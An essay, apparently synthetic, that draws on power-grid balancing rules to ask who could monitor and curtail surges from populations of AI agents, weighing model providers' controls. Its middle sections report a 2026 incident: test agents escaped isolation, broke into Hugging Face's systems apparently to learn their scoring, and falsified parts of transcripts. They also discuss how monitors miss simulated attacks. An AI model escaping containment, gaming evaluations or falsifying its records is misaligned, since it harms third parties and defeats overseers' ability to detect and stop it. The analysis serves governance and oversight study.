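# Who could act as a balancing authority for populations of AI agents

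## How grid operators contain devices that act together

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as placing an order or editing a file, with limited human direction. Many firms can run agents on the same model at once, and those agents may respond alike to the same input. One news report or price change could set off thousands of similar actions within minutes. A question for AI governance is whether some body should watch for such surges and have the power to damp them.

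Supply and demand on a power grid must match from second to second, and for decades an organisation called a balancing authority has kept them matched in each area. When many devices switch together, the balancing authority sees the effect on its instruments and brings in spare capacity. As a last resort, it has local companies disconnect customers, under rules that bind those companies. Nobody holds that combination of powers over AI agents. Candidates for the role include model providers (the companies that train models and offer access to them), cloud companies, online platforms, market regulators, safety institutes, governments, and an industry body that does not exist yet. There is also a case for giving the role to no one.

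A balancing authority's daily work is narrower than the name suggests and depends on more parties. The North American rules show this well because they are public and assign each duty to a named kind of operator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that began as a voluntary council, writes them as reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approves them, which makes them binding in the United States.

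### Who does what on a grid

NERC's glossary defines a balancing authority as the entity that plans generation ahead of time, balances demand and resources within its area, and supports the frequency of the interconnection in real time. An interconnection is a group of areas whose generators turn in step. The Eastern Interconnection covers most of the continent east of the Rocky Mountains, and a large disturbance in Florida shows up on a frequency meter in Manitoba within seconds.

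A transmission operator manages the high-voltage lines and transformers in one locality. Its problem differs from the balancing authority's because an area can have exactly enough power in total while one line is close to overload. The transmission operator can switch lines, ask for generation to move from one side of a bottleneck to the other, and order load cuts.

The reliability coordinator sits above both, and NERC's glossary describes it as the highest level of authority for reliable operation. It has a view across a wide area and can step in during an emergency or a day ahead of one. Under NERC's *EOP-011-1 Emergency Operations*, which FERC approved in 2015 and later versions have replaced, each balancing authority and transmission operator writes an emergency plan. The reliability coordinator then has 30 days to check the plan against everyone else's for conflicts and dependencies.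 PJM, which runs the grid across all or part of thirteen states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds all three roles.

In their ordinary roles, none of these operators can switch off an individual car charger. The wires into homes belong to a local company that NERC calls a distribution provider, which opens the circuit when a higher-level operator orders it to.

### A number that assigns the correction

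North American generators produce alternating current at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If demand exceeds supply, they all slow down a little and the frequency falls. A dispatcher who sees 59.95 Hz knows that the interconnection is short of power, but she can't tell whether the shortage is in her own area or a thousand miles away.

Area control error (ACE) settles the matter. Leaving out a small correction for metering error, the formula is:

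ACE = (NIa − NIs) − 10B(Fa − Fs)

- NIa is the area's actual net interchange: the power flowing out over its ties to other areas, minus the power flowing in, in megawatts (MW). Exports count as positive.
- NIs is the net interchange that the area had scheduled with its neighbours.
- Fa is the actual frequency and Fs the scheduled frequency, both in Hz.
- B is the area's frequency bias setting, in MW per 0.1 Hz. It is a negative number, because output should rise when frequency falls. The factor of 10 converts it to MW per Hz.

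When frequency drops, generators across the interconnection automatically put out more power, and the extra flows to wherever the shortage is. A helping area then exports more than it had scheduled. If its control system treated that surplus as an error, it would reduce its generators' output and withdraw the help. The bias term, B, stands for the help the area should be giving at the current frequency, and the formula takes that amount out of the error. FERC's *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard* gives the same two purposes for the setting: to account for the area's contribution to the interconnection, and to discourage withdrawal of that contribution by its control systems.

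In an invented example, 200,000 car chargers of 7 kW each, all in one area, start on the same price signal and add 1,400 MW of demand more or less at once. The interconnection consists of ten equal areas, each with a B of −280 MW per 0.1 Hz, so together they respond with 2,800 MW for every 0.1 Hz. Frequency therefore falls by 0.05 Hz, to 59.95 Hz, and each area puts out 140 MW more than before. The home area covers 140 MW of its new demand and imports the other 1,260 MW from its nine neighbours.

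| | Interchange against schedule | Bias term, −10B(Fa − Fs) | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home area | −1,260 MW | −140 MW | −1,400 MW |
| Each neighbour | +140 MW | −140 MW | 0 MW |

The home area's dispatcher reads −1,400 MW, the full size of the charger surge, without knowing that chargers caused it. Each neighbour's dispatcher reads zero, although his generators are working harder than planned. From these readings, the home dispatcher knows that the correction is her job, and the neighbours know to leave it alone, which matters nearly as much. An older text, NERC's *IRO 005 4 Implementation Plan*, contained an explicit ban on a balancing authority adjusting its generation to restore the interconnection's frequency beyond its bias share and agreed changes to its schedule, because such help may overload transmission lines.

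Balancing authorities need accurate and reliable instruments to do this. Under NERC's *BAL-005-1*, their frequency meters must be accurate to 0.001 Hz and work for at least 99.95% of the year, which allows about four and a half hours of outage. The standard also requires readings at least every six seconds. In the charger case, a meter error of 0.001 Hz would shift the home area's ACE by 2.8 MW, the load of 400 chargers. If a balancing authority cannot calculate its ACE for more than 30 consecutive minutes, it must tell its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of when the calculation first failed.

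The formula also depends on an agreement made beforehand. Two of its five quantities are schedules, which provide the baseline for the measurements. A third, B, is an area's share of a common duty that the areas have divided among themselves. BAL-001-2, a later standard that FERC (2015) approved, added a frequency component to how NERC measures each area's ACE, so an area short of power is allowed less error the further frequency has fallen.

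### From automatic response to ordered cuts

In the first seconds after the chargers start, the response is automatic. Governors on the generators sense the shafts slowing and admit more steam or water, and many motors draw slightly less power as frequency falls. Together these effects stop the decline at 59.95 Hz, but they do not restore frequency to 60 Hz, and they leave the home area relying on its neighbours for 1,260 MW.

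The home area is responsible for bringing frequency and imports back to schedule. Its control system sends new set points to generators every few seconds, and if those generators reach their limits, the operator calls on reserves, which are capacity held ready for sudden needs. The best-known kind is contingency reserve. FERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, which approved the rule for it, describes its use as replacing the capacity and energy lost when generation or transmission equipment fails. A balancing authority that suffers such a loss generally has 15 minutes to bring its ACE back. The operator can meet a surge in demand with many of the same machines, but the surge falls under the ordinary balancing limit, which allows an excursion of up to 30 minutes. The contingency reserve rule was designed for failures such as a broken power station and does not quite fit a surge caused by many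 chargers.

If the operator has enough reserve, it can cover the surge from the chargers, probably within a quarter of an hour and without any customer noticing. A surge that came at the same time every night would hardly count as a disturbance, because the operator would forecast it and schedule generation to meet it. The surge becomes a problem when it is unexpected and reserves are already low.

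The same 2011 implementation plan lists what a balancing authority should then do. It uses all available generating capacity and deploys all its operating reserve. It interrupts exports and cuts supply to customers who have agreed to this in return for cheaper power. It asks other balancing authorities for emergency help, has its reliability coordinator declare an energy emergency, and reduces load by such means as public appeals and lower voltage. The emergency plans under EOP-011-1 include similar steps and add a few others, such as cutting the utility's own electricity use and asking government agencies to run their energy-saving programmes.

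Only the reliability coordinator may declare an Energy Emergency Alert, on its own initiative or at a balancing authority's request. NERC defines three levels. At level 1, the area has committed all its available generation and its operators are worried about keeping their contingency reserves. At level 2, the area can no longer meet its expected energy requirements and has begun to manage load, but it still holds the minimum reserve. At level 3, it cannot keep even the minimum reserve, and cuts to firm load (customers who never agreed to interruption) are imminent or under way. Before asking for level 3, a balancing authority must run every available generator and use every demand reduction its contracts allow. The reliability coordinator may skip levels if conditions change quickly. From level 2 on, the balancing authority must update the coordinator at least every hour.

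Load shedding is the last step. Relays on local circuits trip automatically when frequency falls far below normal, at around 59.5 Hz in much of North America. Operators also shed load manually, choosing which circuits to open. Emergency plans have to minimize overlap between the two, because once an operator has disconnected a neighbourhood by hand, the relay there has nothing left to trip if the frequency falls further.

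Shedding load by circuit is crude. In the charger example, suppose each circuit serves 1,000 homes, every home draws 1.5 kW, and one in five is also charging a car. Each circuit then carries 2.9 MW. To remove 1,400 MW, distribution providers would have to cut off about 480 circuits and 480,000 homes, and more than half of the 200,000 chargers would still be running elsewhere. Operators would rotate the cuts so that no home went without power for long, but most of the households that lost power would not have a charger.

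The written procedure also sets out in advance when and how an emergency ends. Once the balancing authority can again meet both its load and its reserve requirement, it asks the reliability coordinator to end the alert, and the coordinator notifies its neighbours and the operators in its own area.

### The duty to obey

An instruction to cut load costs somebody money and makes many people angry, so it needs legal force. NERC's standard IRO-001-4 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers to comply with their reliability coordinator's operating instructions, unless compliance is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. NERC's *TOP-001-3 — Transmission Operations* gives balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers a similar duty to follow their transmission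 operator's instructions. A company that cannot comply must tell the transmission operator, and under a later version, *TOP-001-6*, it must be able to produce the safety or legal requirement it relied on.

NERC can enforce an approved standard under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce one independently, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). This authority comes from section 215, in Part II of the Federal Power Act. FERC's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2016) confirms that the Act's main civil penalty applies to violations of Part II. The maximum penalty was 1 million dollars per violation per day before the 2016 adjustment. As of August 2026, it is 1,584,648 dollars, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*.

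That is a maximum, and actual penalties can be far lower. At 100 dollars per megawatt-hour, a company that ignored an order might gain 140,000 dollars from selling 1,400 MW for an hour, and one day's maximum penalty is about eleven times that. At emergency prices, which can reach thousands of dollars per megawatt-hour, the gain would exceed the penalty. The penalty probably matters less for its size than as a signal that compliance is mandatory, and utilities that will deal with the same regulator for decades have other reasons to comply.

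These duties apply to a short list of companies. The list does not include car owners, charger manufacturers, or the firm whose app sent the price signal in the example. The chain of command reaches a fleet of devices only where the devices plug into somebody's wires.

### How well grids contain device fleets

In July 2024, the grid in the eastern United States contained a large group of devices that acted together, although nobody controlled them. The event resembled the charger example, except that demand fell instead of rising. After a series of faults on a power line in northern Virginia, about 1,500 MW of data centre load switched to backup power almost at once, because the protection equipment at many sites counted the faults in a similar way. Frequency across the Eastern Interconnection rose by a little under 0.05 Hz. No operator had ordered the disconnection or planned for it, but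 spare capacity in the system as a whole absorbed the shock and there was no blackout. NERC then published a review warning that such events could grow as data centres do.

The recurring problem is that many devices share the same settings. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that convert their output into alternating current. Most inverters follow the grid's voltage within milliseconds. FERC notes that some respond to a disturbance by cutting their output or disconnecting because no one configured them to do otherwise, and it cites a dozen NERC reports on how they behave. One machine dropping out is a nuisance, but a hundred thousand with the same threshold can drop out together, and the grid then loses as much power as if a power station had shut down.

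Germany had that problem on a large scale. Its connection rules in the 2000s required small solar installations to disconnect immediately if frequency rose above 50.2 Hz (European grids run at 50 Hz). The rule was harmless while few roofs had panels, but by about 2011 the installations with this setting could produce several times the 3,000 MW of fast reserve that all of continental Europe held against sudden losses. On a sunny day, a modest surplus of power could have raised frequency above 50.2 Hz, causing these installations to disconnect together and leaving a shortage larger than the reserve could cover.

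Control rooms could not have fixed this problem as it happened. In July 2012 the German government issued a System Stability Ordinance, which required network operators to have roughly 315,000 installations larger than 10 kW retrofitted. The programme ran for about three years. Technicians changed settings or replaced equipment so that panels would reduce their output gradually or disconnect at different frequencies, which removed the danger of them all disconnecting at once.

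South Australia went further and gave its operators a way to disconnect devices remotely. At midday in mild weather, rooftop solar there can supply so much of the state's demand that too little is left for the large generators that keep the grid stable. Since September 2020, anyone who installs or upgrades a rooftop system has had to appoint a "relevant agent" (unrelated to AI agents), a company on a state register that can remotely disconnect and reconnect the system. When the Australian Energy Market Operator expects too little demand, it instructs the network companies, which pass the instruction to the relevant agents to disconnect systems. Operators first used the arrangement in March 2021, and used it again over several days in November 2022 after a storm cut the state's main link to its neighbour.

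This scheme is the closest that electricity grids come to selectively curtailing a fleet of consumer devices, but it has three weaknesses. Systems that predate the rule are not covered unless their owners upgrade them. A panel whose internet connection has failed will not receive the instruction. The grid operator also depends on private companies to carry out an order that does not benefit their customers, so the register and the legal duty matter as much as the software.

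Britain began with the design of the chargers. Under regulations that took effect in June 2022, new home and workplace chargers must by default wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before they respond to a scheduled start or a similar change. The maker must be able to raise that limit remotely to 30 minutes, and the driver can cancel the delay. With the default delay, the 200,000 chargers in the example would still add 1,400 MW, but at about 140 MW a minute, which reserves can follow far more easily than a single step. The delay works without any authority detecting a problem or issuing an order, but it doesn't help if the total is too large for the evening's supply.

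The British government plans to license the companies that send control signals to devices, which it calls load controllers. The Energy Act 2023 gives ministers the power to make load control a licensed activity, and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would run the licence. Related proposals would put stricter cybersecurity duties on any firm that can control 300 MW or more, equivalent to about 43,000 chargers at 7 kW each. The reasoning is that a firm that can move as much power as a mid-sized power station should answer to the regulator much as a power station does, even if it owns only software.

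These cases support a weaker premise than the one usually drawn from the grid. Operators contain the combined effect of a fleet of devices within seconds, as long as that effect is small relative to their reserves. Where a fleet has outgrown those reserves, the solution has been legal and engineering changes that took years. In Germany, those changes came after the devices were already installed on roofs.

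### What operators cannot see behind the meter

A balancing authority has the great advantage that it can correct a surge without knowing the cause. But to predict how net demand will behave in the next disturbance, it needs to know something about the devices connected to the grid, and it can't tell them apart from the total alone. From the control room, a new charger looks the same as a new electric oven, and a rooftop panel looks like a household that has stopped using power.

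Regulators are slowly working on this. In February 2026, FERC approved NERC's definition of a distributed energy resource as a generator or storage device that connects to a local distribution system and can supply power alongside the main grid, including one behind a customer's meter. It also approved new standards for the data that companies must supply for computer models of the grid. Modelers represent small inverter-based equipment in aggregate, without a list of individual installations, using a composite model that treats a whole district's devices as one machine. Equipment too small to have a material effect on the main grid, even in aggregate, stays outside the mandatory standards. Some areas have no registered distribution provider to supply the data, so FERC directed NERC to determine who should.

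The definition covers only devices that can supply power, such as a home battery. An ordinary car charger only consumes power, so the 200,000 chargers in the example would not count as distributed energy resources, however closely their actions were synchronized.

A balancing authority refreshes its ACE every few seconds, but under one of the standards in the same 2026 order, planners must compare their models of the system with its real behaviour only once every 24 months at a minimum. That is a long interval for a fleet of devices, because one software update can change the behaviour of every device overnight.

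### Four tests for any candidate

From all this one can draw four tests for a body that wanted to do the same job for AI agents.

A balancing authority for AI agents would need to measure their combined effect while it is still under way, and have some way to tell how much each party contributed. Grid operators do this using a common signal that anyone can read and schedules that everyone has agreed to. They don't need to know what each device is doing, though it would be useful.

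A balancing authority for AI agents would need reserves, meaning capacity held ready to replace a sudden loss or absorb a sudden surge. Reserves are expensive because they mostly sit idle, and on the grid somebody pays for them even when nothing goes wrong.

A balancing authority for AI agents would need a way to curtail them, which means ordering a partial or complete reduction in their activity. The grid's version of curtailment works fast but affects many people who had nothing to do with the problem, while South Australia's is more precise but relies on intermediaries. Both versions need a rule for ending the curtailment.

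A balancing authority for AI agents would also need a legal mandate, so that the parties who control the switches must obey, know the grounds on which they can refuse, and face a penalty if they refuse without grounds. A distribution provider that cuts off a neighbourhood can point to an instruction it had to follow, which is easier to explain to customers than a decision a company made on its own judgement.

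No single organisation on the grid passes all four tests on its own. The balancing authority monitors the system, generating companies own most of the reserves, distribution providers own the switches, and the mandate comes from FERC and Congress through NERC. The mandate covers large customers as well as small, so an operator can have a data centre disconnected like any other load. The balancing authority can rely on the other parties because they must follow its instructions. A candidate for the AI role that lacks one of the four should therefore still pass if another organisation has the missing piece and would be obliged to supply it.

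### A population of purchasing agents

Here, an agent population means all the AI agents in use at one time that run on the same model, or on models similar enough to act alike. The agents need not know of each other or work for the same firm. Like the German solar panels, they share a way of reacting that nobody chose with the whole population in mind. Each deployer (a firm that puts agents to work for its own purposes) sees one agent, or a few hundred, and has no reason to ask how many others would react the same way.

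In a hypothetical case, some 300,000 purchasing agents place and manage orders for many deployers. Of these, 180,000 use one model through the service of the company that trained it. Another 90,000 use the same model through two cloud companies that act as compute hosts, meaning they own or rent out the computers it runs on. The last 30,000 run a similar open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Within 20 minutes of a news report about a supplier that all the deployers use, half of the agents each cancel an order with it. At $2,000 an order, the supplier loses $300 million of business.

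| Route to the model | Agents | Cancellations, if half of each group cancels | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own service | 180,000 | 90,000 | 180 million dollars |
| The same model through two clouds | 90,000 | 45,000 | 90 million dollars |
| A similar open-weight model | 30,000 | 15,000 | 30 million dollars |
| Total | 300,000 | 150,000 | 300 million dollars |

The even split across the three routes is an assumption. The open-weight model might be more or less cautious, and a deployer's instructions could hold an agent back. On these figures, cancellations average 125 a second. The supplier is the first party that could notice. It sees orders disappear but may not know that software made the decisions, let alone that one model made most of them.

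AI agents have no equivalent of grid frequency, a signal that would show every firm at once that the agents were acting together. They also have no equivalent of a schedule, which may be the more important difference. Grid operators know that frequency should be 60 Hz, so any departure from it is an error, but nobody knows how many of the 300,000 orders should remain after the news. If the report is true, each cancellation may be sensible, and holding the agents back would cost the deployers money. If it is false, a sound business has lost 300 million dollars of orders for no reason. An authority with 20 minutes to respond would often have to act before it could find out whether the report was true.

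Twenty minutes is also short compared with the grid's own deadlines. When a balancing authority reports an emergency, its reliability coordinator has 30 minutes to notify neighbouring operators. The grid can tolerate that delay because governors and relays have already acted by then, but the purchasing agents have no equivalent.

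## Model providers as the controlling body

Of all the candidates, the company that trained the model comes closest to having a switch that works within 20 minutes. When an agent uses a hosted model, the deployer's software sends each decision over the internet to computers run by the provider, or by a cloud company under licence, and waits for a response. Without one, the agent stops, unlike a rooftop panel in South Australia, which can't be controlled once its internet connection fails.

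Providers can therefore act without new equipment, a register of agents, or the deployer's permission, and one decision can reach every agent on their service.

### How a provider can slow or stop agents

Suppose a purchasing agent makes ten calls to the model while cancelling an order. In the first call, the deployer's software sends the news report, the agent's instructions and a list of the tools it may use, along with a key that identifies the deployer's account. The provider's system checks the key and the account's limits, often runs an automated filter over the text, and passes the request to the model. The model may respond with a request to use a tool, for example to look up a contract. The deployer's software runs the tool and sends the result back in a second call. This continues until the order is cancelled, so the provider has ten chances to intervene.

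The mildest intervention is to slow the traffic. Providers already cap the calls an account may make per minute. A call over the cap returns an error, and well-written software waits before trying again. A provider can lower the cap quickly, but caps usually apply to each account separately, so they work better against one runaway customer than against a thousand customers who each do slightly more than usual. Slowing traffic also only postpones the work. If the provider lifts the cap all at once, the waiting agents may produce a second surge.

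A provider can also suspend an account by cancelling its key, which makes the next call fail. Staff have to know which accounts are responsible, and an agent may stop halfway through a task, with one order cancelled and its replacement not yet placed. The more a provider knows about its customers, the more precisely it can choose which accounts to suspend. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the company cut off every user because it could not check nationality in real time.

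Disabling a tool works well when the tool runs on the provider's own machines, as web search often does. But a tool that cancels orders normally belongs to the deployer, so the provider can only block the model's requests to use it, and each deployer may name it differently.

Finally, the provider can change the model for everyone. It can quickly edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. A more thorough change is to withdraw a version and send its traffic to an earlier one, which requires a working stored copy and enough computers to run it. Both are easier in the provider's own apps than in other firms' agents, because those firms write most of their agents' instructions themselves and many choose a fixed version of a model so that the provider's updates won't change how their agents behave.

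Finer controls also exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. So building a partial stop doesn't look like the main obstacle. These controls are useful only once a provider knows something is wrong, and providers have a mixed record of detecting problems.

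### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It then spent two days watching early use and user feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

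On the Tuesday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time. About five days passed between the update's first release and its withdrawal. Noticing the fault took roughly three of those days, and the rollback took about one.

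OpenAI's controls let it change a model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people overnight and replace the model a day or so later. The 24 hours overstate how long an emergency stop would take, since OpenAI kept the service running throughout. It could presumably have shut the model off much sooner if it had been willing to leave people without a replacement.

The weak part was detecting the sycophancy before release. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reaction. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

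Users could see the fault in the text they were reading, which made up for this. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread user reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. In the purchasing case, however, the deployers might be happy with their agents, and the complaint would come from a supplier who has no account with the provider.

### Nine days to identify its own agents

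In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion tested OpenAI's control over agents rather than over a chatbot. OpenAI had not deployed these agents. It was running them internally to measure what the models could do in cybersecurity, so they lacked the safeguards it puts on its products. One of the two models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

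METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test would be scored. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do without human help, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

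In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI sets out what it knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about the tests, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 14 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
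| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the tests | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly | 10 |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said that it had detected the intrusion largely with its own AI and that an autonomous agent system had carried it out. It didn't know whose system it was. It reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

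The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's own infrastructure and was not about Hugging Face either. A day later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Establishing whose agents they were required evidence from both the provider and the victim.

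Stopping the agents went better than finding them, but less smoothly than one might expect of a company acting on its own computers. Staff took the first steps to halt the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. By 23 July they had reported every workload on that family of models shut down, but they later found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. METR found that the attack had wound down long before then, after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July for reasons the investigators could not establish.

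These were in some ways the easiest conditions a provider could have. OpenAI owned the test, had the right to read everything the agents wrote, and could stop them without upsetting a customer. But it had not switched on the monitoring it used elsewhere. The case is therefore good evidence that a provider can lose track of a large group of its own agents, but weaker evidence about how quickly it would notice the same conduct in a product.

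In its defence, OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. It also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Both claims are plausible, but no outsider has confirmed them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the planned remedies were outside its remit. One should also expect monitoring that a company has improved after an incident to catch that incident.

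### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI says it is building a monitoring system that responds to misalignment in tiers, by severity. Misalignment means that a model pursues something its developer or user did not want. For the worst cases, the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" that would act without waiting for a human decision. The lower tiers already exist. One AI system reads an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works, and alerts security staff and researchers if it finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

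According to the technical report, OpenAI aims to send the notification within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. Even if both targets are met, an agent could therefore run for an hour before anyone stopped it. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to the notification, and on company-wide tools that halt tests by type of agent or task. The tools it describes are for its own research and testing, not for customers' agents.

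On 10 August 2026, Casar (2026) and 28 other members of the House of Representatives sent Altman 23 questions. They asked when OpenAI had fully stopped the agents, when it could have halted the incident, and what that would have required. They also asked how often in the past year its internal agents had acted outside their authorised limits, and which rules determine when the company must tell affected parties or the government.

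OpenAI replied to the members in a letter dated 31 August, a week after their deadline. According to The Next Web (2026), the company said its engineers are building automated shutdown capabilities, work it had already described publicly. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* adds that OpenAI promised closer monitoring of the tools its systems use and the steps they follow, and said it had made it harder for models under test to reach the internet. The company supplied no log of the hack.

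On 2 September, Casar (2026) called OpenAI's reply insufficient. He listed questions it had not answered, including how many times the company's models had reached the internet without permission and whether it had shared any information with law enforcement or a government agency. Anthropic had received a similar letter about its own incidents, and Casar (2026) complained that its reply also omitted the protocols for escalating and reporting incidents.

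An automatic shutdown can be no better than the monitor that triggers it. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks by an AI system. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The test used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, and monitors may have improved too. False alarms also matter. If a monitor checked a million agent runs a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would shut down 100 harmless runs daily, which helps explain why OpenAI still gives its staff half an hour to check.

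Providers may also lose the ability to read what their agents are thinking. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that changes to its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had made it less auditable and more prone to deception. OpenAI, however, says in a policy statement that it introduced monitoring of Astra's complete record of actions and reasoning. But such records can be wrong. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

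### What a provider can't see

A provider often sees only part of its own model's use, because many providers license their models to cloud companies, which serve the models to their own customers. The contract determines what the provider learns about that traffic, which may be little more than billing totals. The provider can ask the cloud company to slow the agents down, but it may not be able to tell when this is needed.

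Some customers who buy directly also have no-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no copy of their requests after answering them. Law firms and hospitals have good reasons to want this. Such a contract can still allow an automated filter to check each request, and the provider can still count calls, but its staff cannot look back an hour later to see what a thousand agents were all doing at 10:15.

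Even with complete records, the provider would know what its model requested but not what happened next. It might see an agent request a cancellation without learning whether the deployer's software carried it out, how large the order was, or how many other buyers the supplier had left. A provider also has no measurement, like frequency on a power grid, that shows the combined effect of agents' actions. In the Hugging Face case, the company on the receiving end was the one that saw the effect.

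A provider also does not see its rivals' agents. If two providers' models react to the same news in the same way, each provider sees only part of the resulting surge and may judge that part harmless. Pooled monitoring might help, but no provider can set it up alone.

### Duty and money

No law requires a provider to watch for agents that act alike and damp them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call in July 2026 that no law even guarantees that developers can shut a system down when it malfunctions. The European Commission has since gained the power to order a model off the EU market, but this does not oblige a provider to monitor its agents. When OpenAI's staff got the alert of 27 June, they had no equivalent of a reliability coordinator to call.

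A provider also loses money when it cuts customers off. The lost fees may be small. If 90,000 agents each make ten calls at two cents a call, the provider earns $18,000, which is too little to justify letting a harmful surge continue. It could lose more if deployers whose agents are frozen during a busy hour move to a competitor. They may also want compensation, and the provider could not argue that it had been ordered to freeze the agents. The harm from a surge falls largely on people who pay the provider nothing, such as the supplier.

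OpenAI says in its policy statement that it will slow or halt the development or deployment of systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard, as it has done before and as its own safety framework requires. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it called significant cost and delay to its research.

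That record deserves some credit, but it shows a company giving up time on future products after a public embarrassment. The duty here would be to interrupt paying customers on a suspicion, perhaps several times a year, with no scandal to justify it. The GPT-4o episode is less encouraging, because OpenAI gave more weight to evidence that users liked the update than to its testers' unease. Revenue from customers can hardly have influenced the June decision to let the tests continue, however. The staff seem not to have understood what they were looking at, and a legal duty alone would not have fixed that.

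Outsiders could check whether a provider had acted in good faith, but at present the provider decides how much they see. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free use of the models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it noted otherwise. METR also says that when it made judgement calls in drafting, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. It has since called for much deeper access, including, according to The Decoder, complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

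### The provider and the purchasing agents

In the hypothetical case, the 180,000 purchasing agents on the provider's own service cancel 90,000 orders in 20 minutes, or 75 a second. If each cancellation takes ten calls, the provider receives 750 extra calls a second. If it normally handles 20,000 calls a second, its traffic rises by less than 4%, which ordinary variation in traffic could mask.

Individual accounts look no more suspicious. If each deployer runs 200 agents on this service, there are 900 accounts. A typical account then makes 1,000 extra calls over the 20 minutes, or 50 a minute, and may never come near its cap. The provider would notice the surge only if it counted similar requests across all its accounts, which would require a filter that recognises a cancellation whatever the deployer calls it.

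OpenAI's present procedure would be too slow, because the surge ends within the half hour allowed for checking an alert. An autonomous shutdown would be fast enough but would probably never trigger, because it detects agents that do something their developer or user did not want. An agent that drops a doubtful supplier is doing roughly what its deployer asked.

Suppose the provider has built the right kind of counter and it trips five minutes after the news. By then, the agents on its service have cancelled 22,500 orders and have 67,500 left to cancel. The table assumes that agents on the two clouds and on the open-weight model keep cancelling orders at the same pace.

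| Action on the provider's own service at minute 5 | Orders cancelled on all routes by minute 20 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150,000 | 300 million dollars |
| Halve the speed of cancellations | 116,250 | 232.5 million dollars |
| Stop all cancellations | 82,500 | 165 million dollars |

Halving the speed would spread the remaining cancellations over 30 minutes instead of 15. This would reduce the supplier's final losses only if someone used the extra 15 minutes to check whether the report was true and the agents then acted on the answer. Stopping the cancellations entirely would protect more of the supplier's business if the report is false. If the report is true, stopping them would leave 67,500 buyers committed to a failing supplier, and the provider would have to explain to 900 customers why it had overruled them.

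Even if the provider stops its own service completely, 60,000 cancellations, worth $120 million, remain because they never pass through that service. Three quarters of them come from agents that use the same model through two cloud companies, which run it on their own computers.

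## Cloud hosts and online platforms as control points

Those two cloud companies could stop the agents themselves, because each has nearly the same controls over the agents on its service as the provider has over its own. Cloud companies also rent out bare machines, where customers can install any software, including open-weight models.

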